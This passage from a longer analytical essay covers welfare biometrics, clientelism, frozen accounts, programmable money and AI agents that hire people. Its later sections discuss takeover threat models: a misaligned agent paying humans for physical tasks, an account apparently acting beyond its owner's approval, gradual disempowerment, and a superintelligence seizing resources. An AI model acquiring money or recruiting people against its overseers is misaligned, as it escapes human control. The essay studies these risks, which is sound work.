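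Drèze and his co-authors object that only the first stage was randomised. The change in deliveries began across the whole state at once, so the evidence that it reduced theft comes from comparing the months before and after. They also argue that the state was recovering grain stolen earlier, which it could do only once. In their reply in Ideas for India, also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the researchers accept that they should have kept the two kinds of evidence apart but say they are equally confident in both. The randomised part of the study found costs to beneficiaries and no reduction in theft.

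Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar. The state's counts of these cards range from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The survey showed that most belonged to real households, though the government had called them fake. These households tended to be poorer and less educated than average. One card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. Deleting the cards required only an ordinary database. Nobody appears to have wanted anything from these families in return, so this was not coercion, but the state chose to keep a rule that predictably harmed people.

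### Facial recognition since 2025

India has since moved from fingerprints to facial recognition in its nutrition programme for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The government made facial recognition compulsory for take-home rations on 1 July 2025 and removed the app's option to skip it, according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*. When rations are handed out, a local worker photographs the woman with a phone, and AI software compares the picture with her Aadhaar photo, which may be many years old.

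Pulitzer Center's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), an investigation by the Indian outlet Decode, describes a 26-year-old mother whose rations stopped ten weeks after she gave birth. The software couldn't match her to a photograph taken when she was 18, and the one-time password she needed went to a phone her husband had taken to a building site in Delhi. Another woman went without rations for four months of her pregnancy and expected to fail the face check again after the birth, when her face would have changed again.

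By the end of 2025, 59 percent of those eligible had received rations through the system, or 27.9 million of 47.3 million people. (Decode puts the share at 52.7 percent, which doesn't fit those totals.) The software doesn't explain every missed ration, because some centres in Jharkhand had received no food to hand out for two months. Women there still had to come in for face scans because, workers said, the system removed anyone who stayed away too long.

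The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, says the Aadhaar checks eliminate invented beneficiaries and facial recognition confirms that deliveries are genuine. The ministry in charge has published no figures on how much fraud the scans have stopped. In February 2026 it began to accept other identity documents from pregnant women and new mothers if a supervisor approves, but they must still pass the face scan.

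Face scans can help some people, such as labourers with worn fingerprints, and the state of Himachal Pradesh introduced them in its ration shops partly for elderly and disabled customers. But as Tyagi (2026) points out in *AI in Welfare Systems*, being eligible is no longer enough, because the person must also pass the check at every visit. Even if a check worked 98 percent of the time and failures were random, someone who had to pass it every month would have a 22 percent chance of missing at least one ration in a year. In practice the same people tend to fail repeatedly, so fewer people miss out, but those who do lose much more.

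South Africa suspended 67,868 social grants in one quarter, and failed face scans were among the reasons people went unverified, according to AI Incident Database's *Social assistance recipients*. The figures don't separate failed scans from the other causes.

In Bangladesh, some Rohingya refugees reportedly went without rations for months after they declined to update their biometric data with the UN's refugee agency. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list* avoids blaming either side. The agency had leverage, since the families could have had food by giving up their data, but its purpose seems to have been administrative. In 2025, Israel's cabinet approved a more openly contested plan to require people in Gaza to pass facial recognition before collecting food, according to Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to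 require facial recognition*. The report doesn't establish that anyone carried out the plan.

Such tools can save aid agencies money to feed other people. The World Food Programme's *Every meal counts* reports that software for finding duplicate registrations saved more than $431,000 in six months in Mali. But savings alone don't show that every registration the software removed was a duplicate. Muralidharan and colleagues make the same point about the billions of dollars that India says Aadhaar has saved.

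### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence in favour of such systems comes from another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied the biometric cards the state used to pay pensions and the wages from a programme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 sub-districts with about 19 million people. Like Jharkhand's machines, the cards relied on fingerprint matching and needed no advanced AI.

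Workers in the areas that got the cards first received their money 5.8 to 10 days sooner, and the delays varied less. They also spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their earnings from the programme rose by 24 percent while the government spent no more, because less of the money was lost before it reached them. The researchers found no sign that poorer or more vulnerable people lost out, and about nine in ten of those who had used the cards preferred them to the old system. The figures for delays, collection time and earnings are averages for whole areas, where only about half of payments had moved to the cards after two years. The reform also affected wages outside the programme.

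The cards came with a new way of paying people, through bank staff hired in the villages. This seems to have made payments faster for everyone in a village that switched, with or without a card. The cards themselves seem to have reduced theft, which fell only among people who had one. Before the reform, a local official could report work that nobody had done and pocket the wages, and the cards made that harder. The researchers didn't randomise the comparison between people with and without cards, so it is less certain than the overall result.

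Similar technology helped people in Andhra Pradesh and hurt them in Jharkhand, and Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this mainly to what each government wanted. Andhra Pradesh was trying to improve the service, never required a card for payment, and let staff pay people whose fingerprints failed. Jharkhand was trying to save money. It covered more than 90 percent of its ration shops within six months, and its backup for failed scans was a text message, which was no use to people without a phone. With only two states and different programmes, nobody can be sure that priorities made the difference, but they are a more convincing explanation than the technology, since the fingerprint checks were much the same.

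### Venezuela's fatherland card

The Venezuelan government openly tied food to politics. At the end of 2016 President Nicolás Maduro launched the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card. The government used this identity card to allocate subsidised food boxes during severe shortages, through a system that needed only a chip card and a database.

The Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela’s Elections* reports that in the 2017 regional elections, people had to renew their cards at booths called Red Points beside the polling stations, so party workers could see who had turned out. Caracas Chronicles' *It’s Ocariz or my CLAP* (2017) quotes a man who stayed at home and got a text in the afternoon asking him to go and vote. The same article reports a threat that anyone the neighbourhood council caught not voting would lose their food box.

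Freddy Bernal, who ran the food programme, told Reuters that the boxes were "an instrument of the revolution", according to TheBlaze's *Venezuelan government offers its starving people some food* (2018). A single mother told Reuters that she would vote for Maduro because he had promised to keep the boxes coming. She may have seen his promise as an offer, but because she already depended on the food, it also worked as a threat, as with the company house.

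This is clientelism, politicians giving individuals private benefits in exchange for political support. There is good evidence that officials made the threat, but it is less clear how often they carried it out. Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) goes further than the other accounts, describing people who could get a box only if a scan of their card proved they had voted. Catalyst McGill's *El Carnet de la Patria*, from a student journal, reports that people whose payments stopped had to ask ruling-party workers to restore them. If true, this would give the party direct control over individuals' money, but the claim needs a stronger source.

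*How Clientelism Works* (*World Development*, 2023) reports a more systematic test. The state of Barinas unexpectedly had to repeat its election for governor in January 2022, which gave it a campaign that other states didn't have. People in Barinas became more likely to receive food packages than a comparison group elsewhere. So the government did use food to try to win votes, though the ruling party still lost the repeat election. The result concerns extra deliveries and doesn't show that anyone lost food for disobeying.

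A card scan shows whether someone voted but not how. People who trust the secrecy of the ballot can collect the food box and still vote for the opposition. But if they suspect that the card reveals their choice, the government gains more leverage than the technology alone gives it.

### Frozen bank accounts

A government can also use banks to put pressure on people who don't depend on benefits. In February 2022 Canada declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, the first use of the Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The government was responding to the "Freedom Convoy", in which truckers and their supporters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings to protest against COVID-19 rules. The emergency rules required banks to identify customers who were taking part and stop dealing with them, without a court order. Banks searched ordinary customer records, partly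 using names from the police.

The account freezes were coercive because protesters could get their money back by going home, and the government told them so. That doesn't settle whether the freezes were justified, because blockades also do harm and a government may sometimes have to end them. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld this in January 2026, according to *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* (Mach, 2026). The appeal court also found that the way the government shared information and froze accounts breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The government won on some other constitutional points, according to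 its law firm, McCarthy Tétrault (2026).

The emergency lasted nine days, and the first judgment took nearly two years. The courts may have made the next government more cautious, but they ruled too late to help a protester who couldn't pay rent during the emergency.

In 2025 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor and several of its judges over cases involving Israel and the US. The sanctions worked across borders because American firms may not deal with people on the sanctions list, and many foreign banks refuse them too because they need access to the dollar system. Matching customers against the list is a simple database task. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The sanctions were clearly meant to change how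 the court behaved. Guillou's salary did little to protect him because he had difficulty finding anyone who would take his money.

### Programmable money

Programmable money is money whose use the issuer can restrict with software, for example so that it buys only food, expires after a month or works only for a named person. It differs from a programmable payment, such as a standing order, in which the account holder sets the conditions. Programmable money comes up mostly in debates about central bank digital currencies, electronic cash that a central bank would issue to the public.

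Central banks disagree about programmable money. The European Central Bank has said that a digital euro would never be programmable. The Bank of England and the UK Treasury said in January 2024 that they would not program a digital pound. A month later the Reserve Bank of India announced that it would add programmability to its digital rupee trials, so that government agencies could make sure people spent a payment on its intended purpose. It said the money could also have an expiry date or work only in certain areas.

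There are honest reasons to restrict what money can be spent on, such as making sure a fertiliser subsidy pays for fertiliser. Governments don't need a digital currency to do this, since American food-aid cards already work only for approved groceries. Coal companies did something similar a century ago with scrip.

Software could give governments finer control. Cutting off someone's whole income is drastic, and a government may hesitate to do it or face a public outcry. Blocking bus fares on the day of a protest would carry much less political risk and be harder to notice, so the threat would be easier to believe. The European and British promises rule this out as policy, but a later government could change the policy if the system had the capability. A basic income would carry the same risk, since somebody could also restrict or stop it.

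### Local officials and the centre

These systems take some power away from local officials. In Andhra Pradesh, officials lost so much illicit income that they complained to politicians about malfunctions and inconvenience, and the state's leaders almost scrapped a programme that was working well. A worker who collects her wages directly from a bank agent has less reason to stay on good terms with the man who records her hours.

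The reforms did less to remove the power of the people who physically hand things over. A dealer in Jharkhand could still take a recipient's fingerprint and keep some of the rice. In Venezuela, the card strengthened local party workers by helping them see who had voted.

Local discretion also allows for mercy. Drèze and his co-authors give the example of a widow whose fingerprints don't scan. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway because it cost him nothing, but he became unwilling once the state deducted unrecorded grain from his next delivery. In the nutrition programme, Shyamla Devi, a worker in Jharkhand, was told to strike four children off her list after their mothers' scans failed. She still feeds them by stretching her supplies. Supervisors have told workers that future supplies will depend on how many people pass the scan, which would leave her with less food to share among the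 children.

Decisions made centrally affect far more people at once than a corrupt dealer cheating a village. When Jharkhand changed its delivery rule, an additional 1.6 million people received no rations in the first month, counting only the areas that got the machines first. Mistakes on that scale are visible, and complaints from dealers and beneficiaries got the rule withdrawn. The 2017 card cancellations were harder to fight because the state didn't tell the families. In Telangana, people who ask local officials why they lost their food often find that the officials don't know either.

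Andhra Pradesh partly avoided this problem by letting local officials approve people but not refuse them. When a machine rejects someone at a ration shop there, a village revenue officer can vouch for the person and release the food. This leaves some room for fraud, since an officer could vouch for a friend, but officers have much less to threaten people with when they can't refuse them.

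## AI systems that pay people directly

An AI agent is a program that can take a long series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents can use websites and make payments, so they can also hire people, most obviously for physical tasks. In the systems described so far, a company or government made the demands and used software to enforce them. An agent that hires someone may choose the tasks itself.

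### How an agent hires someone

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search a directory of people by location, skills and hourly rate. It can message one of them or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among those who apply. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof of the job, typically a photo that records the time or place, and the agent checks it and releases the money.

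The agent spends this money from a card, account or cryptocurrency wallet that someone has given it access to. It doesn't legally own the money, and that person can normally take the access away.

The jobs are small and sometimes odd. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist had placed the order. Another listing, which gave no reason for the task, paid €9 to a person who walked in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filmed it.

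It isn't clear who would be responsible if something went wrong. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that an agent is not a legal person, so a worker it fails to pay has to pursue someone else, perhaps the website, the agent's developer or the company that owns the account. The worker might also count as an employee, since software that specifies a task in great detail leaves little room for independent judgement.

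Criminal liability is even harder to establish because it usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. An agent with a broad goal might give a worker an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote and couldn't have predicted. If the worker doesn't know what the task is for, both the operator and the worker might have a defence.

### Many sign-ups, little work

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within weeks of its launch and more than 776,000 by July. In early December its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed a count of over 787,000 profiles, so growth seems to have nearly stopped. Registration is free, and some people signed up out of curiosity, including the Iranian lawyer, whom the site then barred from taking jobs because of the country they lived in.

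The advertised bounties provided little actual work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 bounties on 20 February. Some were for hundreds of people, so together they offered 12,049 places. They had drawn 50,953 applications, but only 295 places, about 2 percent, had been filled. Of the 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled.

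In March, Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, which is fewer than one for every hundred people then registered. Becher also reports that Reece Rogers, a *Wired* journalist, had no success on the site even after lowering his asking rate to $5 an hour.

Humans seem to do most of the hiring. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Two rival sites were almost empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the listings. Removing advertisements and other listings that weren't tasks left 779. The sites labelled 676 of these as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots. Those 72 were posted under only 20 names.

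Nobody outside the sites can verify those labels. In February, about a third of bounties had arrived through channels that are meant for software but that people can also use. All of those bounties were labeled "human". Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in October that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

People mostly use RentAHuman to hire other people, so it is poor evidence that AI systems have become important employers. It does show that an agent with money could easily find applicants. They would often have to reveal a good deal about themselves. Of the tasks YeckehZaare examined, 31 percent asked for proof of identity, and 19 percent required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. Workers can't reliably tell whether they are dealing with a person or a program.

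### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has let agents manage staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's agent in Stockholm recruited a barista for a café in much the same way.

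In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it. For months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training, until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

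These agents are not yet good at business. The shop had made no profit by August, and *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September report that it had no customers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in its first week of ordering stock, the Stockholm agent bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

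Luna's mildness is weak evidence of how AI managers would behave elsewhere, since Luna is one agent in an experiment that its owners were watching closely. The staff are also protected however Luna behaves, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An operator under pressure to cut costs might not provide that protection. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson worries that Anthropic's document on how its models should behave has nothing about AIs employing humans.

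### Buying help for goals nobody intended

Some AI safety researchers worry about what an agent might buy if its goals differed from those its developers intended. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to acquire them. Money could also make up for an agent's lack of a body. Many physical tasks still require a person, and an agent that can pay people to do them doesn't have to persuade or blackmail anyone.

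There is little evidence that AI systems have paid people directly. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account named after a coding assistant that was advertising parts of its work to humans. They thought it might be an agent acting in ways its owner hadn't approved, but they couldn't rule out that a person was running it. Nothing about the account suggests an attempt to escape anyone's control.

Human criminals can also hire help, but they can do many things without accomplices. When an AI agent needs people to do physical tasks, each person it approaches could refuse or report it, provided they understand what they are being asked to do.

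### When an offer becomes a threat

An agent that offers a stranger €9 to walk in circles has no leverage over them, because they are no worse off if they refuse. If a person lives on 600 a month and an agent offers another 1,400 for regular work, they will accept anything up to 1.20 on the scale from the first section. That is the same limit as for someone who has 2,000 and would fall to 600 by refusing. A large enough offer can therefore get a person to do things as unpleasant as a threat can, although the agent has to pay for them.

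The arrangement turns into coercion if the person's alternatives get worse after they accept and the agent exploits this. They might give up their old job, lose touch with other employers or move somewhere with higher rent. The agent can then threaten to end the work unless they accept new demands, for no extra pay, that they would have refused at the start. The case for calling this coercion is stronger if the agent caused the decline, for example by insisting that the person work for nobody else.

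RentAHuman's one-off jobs are far from giving an AI leverage over people. Andon Market comes closer, because its staff have regular wages to lose. Their guaranteed pay and human employer protect them more than the leniency that Luna, the AI manager, has shown so far.

### A company run by AI

Arbel and his co-authors propose giving AI agents a legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Each official action would need a digital certificate tying it to the A-corp, and a public registry would show what each agent had authority to do. For example, one agent might be authorized to spend up to $10,000 and another only to read email.

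The unpaid worker on RentAHuman would then know which company had hired them and could sue it. Arbel and colleagues also expect this to discourage bad behaviour. An A-corp that harmed someone would pay damages, leaving less money for its goals, so the AI systems running it would have a reason to be careful even if obeying the law was not one of their goals. They think voluntary registration would not be enough, since people buying something illegal would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They argue that the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they have.

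One objection is that an A-corp would give a badly motivated AI the resources it needed to turn on people later. Arbel and his co-authors reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and less visibly. Under their scheme, a court could seize the AI's assets, and the AI would have less reason to break the rules because it could pursue its goals lawfully. They admit in a footnote that if the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner may take the profits. They suggest an owner might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

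Another objection is that AI-run firms (A-corps) would accumulate resources until they controlled much of the economy. Proponents reply that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that build AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps as a basic income. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had a good record.

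The comparison with today's AI companies is fair, but the rest of the reply depends on governments being willing and able to tax and restrain these firms. A government might hesitate if A-corps employed many of its voters or supplied most of its revenue. Registration would also do little to reduce leverage over staff. Workers are better off if they can sue for unpaid wages, but a lawful employer can still threaten to dismiss them.

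### Whether economic security makes people harder to recruit

The same scale suggests that poorer people are cheaper to recruit. A payment of 100 is worth as much to someone with 600 a month as 333 is to someone with 2,000. If people refuse harmful work partly because they can afford to, raising their incomes should make them more expensive to recruit.

The most relevant field evidence comes from Liberia. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied about 1,100 men, mostly former fighters, many of whom were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who was offered a programme of farm training, counselling and farming supplies. Fourteen months after it ended, those who had taken part farmed more and earned about $12 more a month. They spent about a fifth fewer hours on illicit work, though most did not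 give it up entirely. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries when war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

A supply problem left some of the men without their farming supplies, and they were expecting cash instead. These men reduced their illicit and mercenary activity the most. Training without supplies or the prospect of money seemed to do little. Blattman and Annan conclude that future and continuing income is especially good at keeping men out of such work, probably because they would risk losing it by leaving to fight. This favours regular payments over a single grant. However, the lottery did not decide who was left waiting for cash, so this finding is less certain than the main results.

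The Liberian evidence also complicates the argument that a basic income makes people more independent. If the men stayed home because they feared losing the payment, whoever controlled the payment had leverage over them. That leverage helped keep people out of a war, but another payer could use it for harmful purposes.

No study has tested whether economic security makes people refuse harmful work for an AI. A man approached by a mercenary recruiter knows roughly what he is being asked to do, but someone who takes a photograph for an AI agent may not know what it is for, and a higher income wouldn't tell them. A large enough offer can also tempt someone who is financially secure. The former fighters were very poor, and $12 a month would hardly change the decisions of a well-paid engineer with access to something valuable.

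An agent may also need to recruit only one person, so a programme that makes most people harder to recruit may do little if the agent can keep asking until it finds someone desperate. This is a reason to give everyone a basic income, since it would raise the incomes of the people who are cheapest to recruit. But RentAHuman lists people in more than 100 countries, and if one of them introduced a basic income, an agent could still recruit in the others.

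## What happens when people's work is no longer needed

The power to withhold labour is the influence people have because others need their work and they can stop doing it. For example, an AI agent that pays someone to photograph a building needs a person because it has no body. If few people are willing to do the job, they can ask for more money. The power to withhold labour limits leverage mainly by making threats harmful to whoever carries them out. A coal company that evicted all its striking miners got its houses back, but had nobody to dig coal until it found replacements.

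*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have also relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and staff. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Most people also pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced, and a government could hardly afford to force everyone. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

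Being needed has not always made people freer. Because Caribbean planters needed freed people's labour, they used the courts to keep them on the estates. Workers did best where they were both needed and free to leave. If employers no longer needed people's work, they would have no reason to force them to do it. But a firm or government might still want people's land, votes or silence, and people would have less to bargain with if no one needed their labour.

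### How automation could remove this power

Strikes would probably weaken first, because a company whose software keeps half its revenue coming in may be able to wait until the strikers' savings run out.

People may then stop learning the work. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment," firms train fewer people for jobs they expect to automate, and students avoid those jobs. After some years, an employer who wanted to go back to human workers might not find enough.

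Governments would next lose income from taxes on wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders, and ε reflects how much taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output when workers receive 60 percent of income, and at most 18 percent when they receive 20 percent. Irwin and colleagues propose making up the lost revenue with a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. That could fund the government, but the government would then depend on AI for money and have less reason to care whether its citizens could earn a living.

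The last stage would be to automate the state's own staff, including officials, police and soldiers. Citizens might keep all their legal rights, but the government could then ignore those rights without risking a tax revolt, a general strike or a mutiny.

This process may be uneven, and it might stop partway. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in a port but the rest still needs people, those people can close the port. Their power could even grow for a while. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do everything. If that is right, rising wages would not guarantee that workers would keep their power. The full argument also depends on AI taking over physical work, since a country that still needed human electricians would have to keep them reasonably content.

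### The American labour share

People who think this has already begun often cite the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent in the US nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent, in late 1960. Across the whole economy, the share of gross domestic income going to pay and benefits also fell to a record low of 49.6 percent, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

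Most of the decline in the labor share came too early for today's AI to have caused it. The share stayed around 63 percent until the end of the twentieth century and has been falling since the early 2000s, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that the drop since the pandemic happened within industries, not because business shifted towards industries that employ fewer people. They think it looks like an ordinary business cycle, in which the share falls during a recovery and later rises.

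Others find the recent fall in labor's share more unusual. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* points out that the share fell while unemployment was low, when workers used to be able to win a larger one. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technology played some part, though technology covers much more than AI. It finds less evidence that firms had gained market power for other reasons. If the share doesn't recover as the current expansion continues, the business-cycle explanation will be harder to believe.

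AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in factories and other buildings that would have employed more people. He expects slower wage growth, but probably not mass unemployment.

None of these figures measures how much employers need people. Total hours worked in the third quarter were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, and hourly pay was up 0.7 percent after inflation. Employers were using about as much labour as before and keeping more of the income from it.

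The bargaining example from the section on jobs shows that the labour share can fall a lot without workers losing power. AI could do part of the job but also made the employee more productive, and the wage ended up unchanged. As a share of what the employee produced, it fell from 59 to 45 percent, but the firm would still lose 1,400 a month if the employee walked out.

A more direct measure would be how much output a firm or country would lose if people stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

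### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without the sudden AI takeover that many discussions of AI risk imagine, and even if every AI system did what its operator asked. People have explicit control over the economy and the state through deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. They also have implicit control, because neither the economy nor the state can run without them.

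Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, without anyone having to vote for it. Customers have money mostly because someone needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere unless a government redirected it, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Explicit control would weaken too, since a boycott does little harm to a company whose main customers are other companies' AI systems.

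Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now, on dividends, state benefits or a basic income, but have little say in how the economy develops. More and more economic activity would serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure. They compare people's position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence over the states they live in.

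Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could be almost free while food and housing became unaffordable. A basic income would help only if it rose with those prices.

People might foresee this and still fail to stop it. A company that insists on careful human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back could fall behind its rivals. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few equivalent taxes or rules apply to software.

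The state could make up for people's lost wages by redistributing the gains from AI. But if most citizens lived on government payments, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the government would have economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a basic income will make people independent.

The argument is plausible but untested, and its weakest step may be the claim that competition will defeat attempts to slow automation. Rich countries have kept bans on child labour for generations, although child workers would be cheap. But no country lost a large part of its economy or military strength through those bans, as it might by refusing to automate. People can also own the companies that run AI, which would give them some explicit control even if nobody needed their work, but most people currently own very little of these companies.

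### Money from AI and money from oil

Another version of the argument compares AI to oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing what its people produce. The "resource curse" is the tendency of such countries to have worse government and more poverty than others. Some writers warn that AI could bring a similar "intelligence curse".

They start by asking why powerful institutions invest in ordinary people at all. One reason is that the institutions profit from it. A government that builds a school can later tax the graduates, and a company that offers good benefits can attract better staff. The other reason is that people can remove rulers by voting or by revolt. Oil weakens the first reason because the government's money comes from oil rather than from people's work. AI could weaken it more, since oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs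 people to run its wells, offices and army.

This suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022 company taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies provided a similar share, the comparison with oil states would become more relevant.

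Oil states differ greatly. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

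Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats spend money on their people when they fear a revolt. So a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still look after them if they can threaten him. This is only partly reassuring, because AI could also help a ruler detect and suppress revolts. And although Omanis got better health care, they still couldn't vote the sultan out.

Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen, and the country is still a democracy. But it already had decades of stable democracy, an efficient civil service and little corruption before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

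Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) argued that comparing oil states with other countries confuses the effect of oil with the effects of their different histories. They followed countries over long periods and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began only around the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had gone to foreign companies.

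The evidence suggests that easy money can make a government less accountable, especially if its institutions were already weak and it controls the money itself. If that carries over to AI, established democracies have some protection. But Norway's government needs its people's money less, not their work. Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and staff the government, so their experience can't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people at all. AI may also produce less easy money than oil, because if competition pushed prices down, much of the benefit would go to the people and businesses that use AI.

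### Refusing to produce for a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that people could bargain even with a far stronger AI that cared nothing for them. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, no government can punish it, and it has one chance to take what it wants.

If people mine plenty of zinc to sell, the AI steals it. Each miner can foresee this and so produces only what they need for themselves, without anyone having to organise a strike. This leaves little worth stealing, and the AI could make better use of the energy and computing power a raid would take. It can ignore people or pay them in advance to mine more. If it pays them, they keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI would seize what little they had.

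Write E for what the AI gains from trading and I for what it gains from ignoring people and getting on with other things. It has to wait for the zinc, so it counts the trade as worth only βE, where β is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient AI. It pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E.

Suppose E is 100 and I is 60. The AI then trades if β is at least 0.6. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it could live indefinitely. But if its own mining robots were nearly as good, the value of I might be 98, and β would have to be at least 0.98. If the value of I were 100 or more, the AI would never trade, however patient it was.

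The result therefore depends on the assumption that E is larger than I, meaning that trading with people is worth more to the AI than ignoring them. Thompson defends the value of human work with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. An AI that is better than people at both mining and engineering may still let them mine so that it can concentrate on engineering.

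However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people earn enough to live on. They need land, food and energy, which the AI could also use. If the land that feeds a miner could power robots that dig more zinc, the AI would gain more by taking the land. Thompson's model leaves this possibility out, because in the model people who are ignored keep enough to live on.

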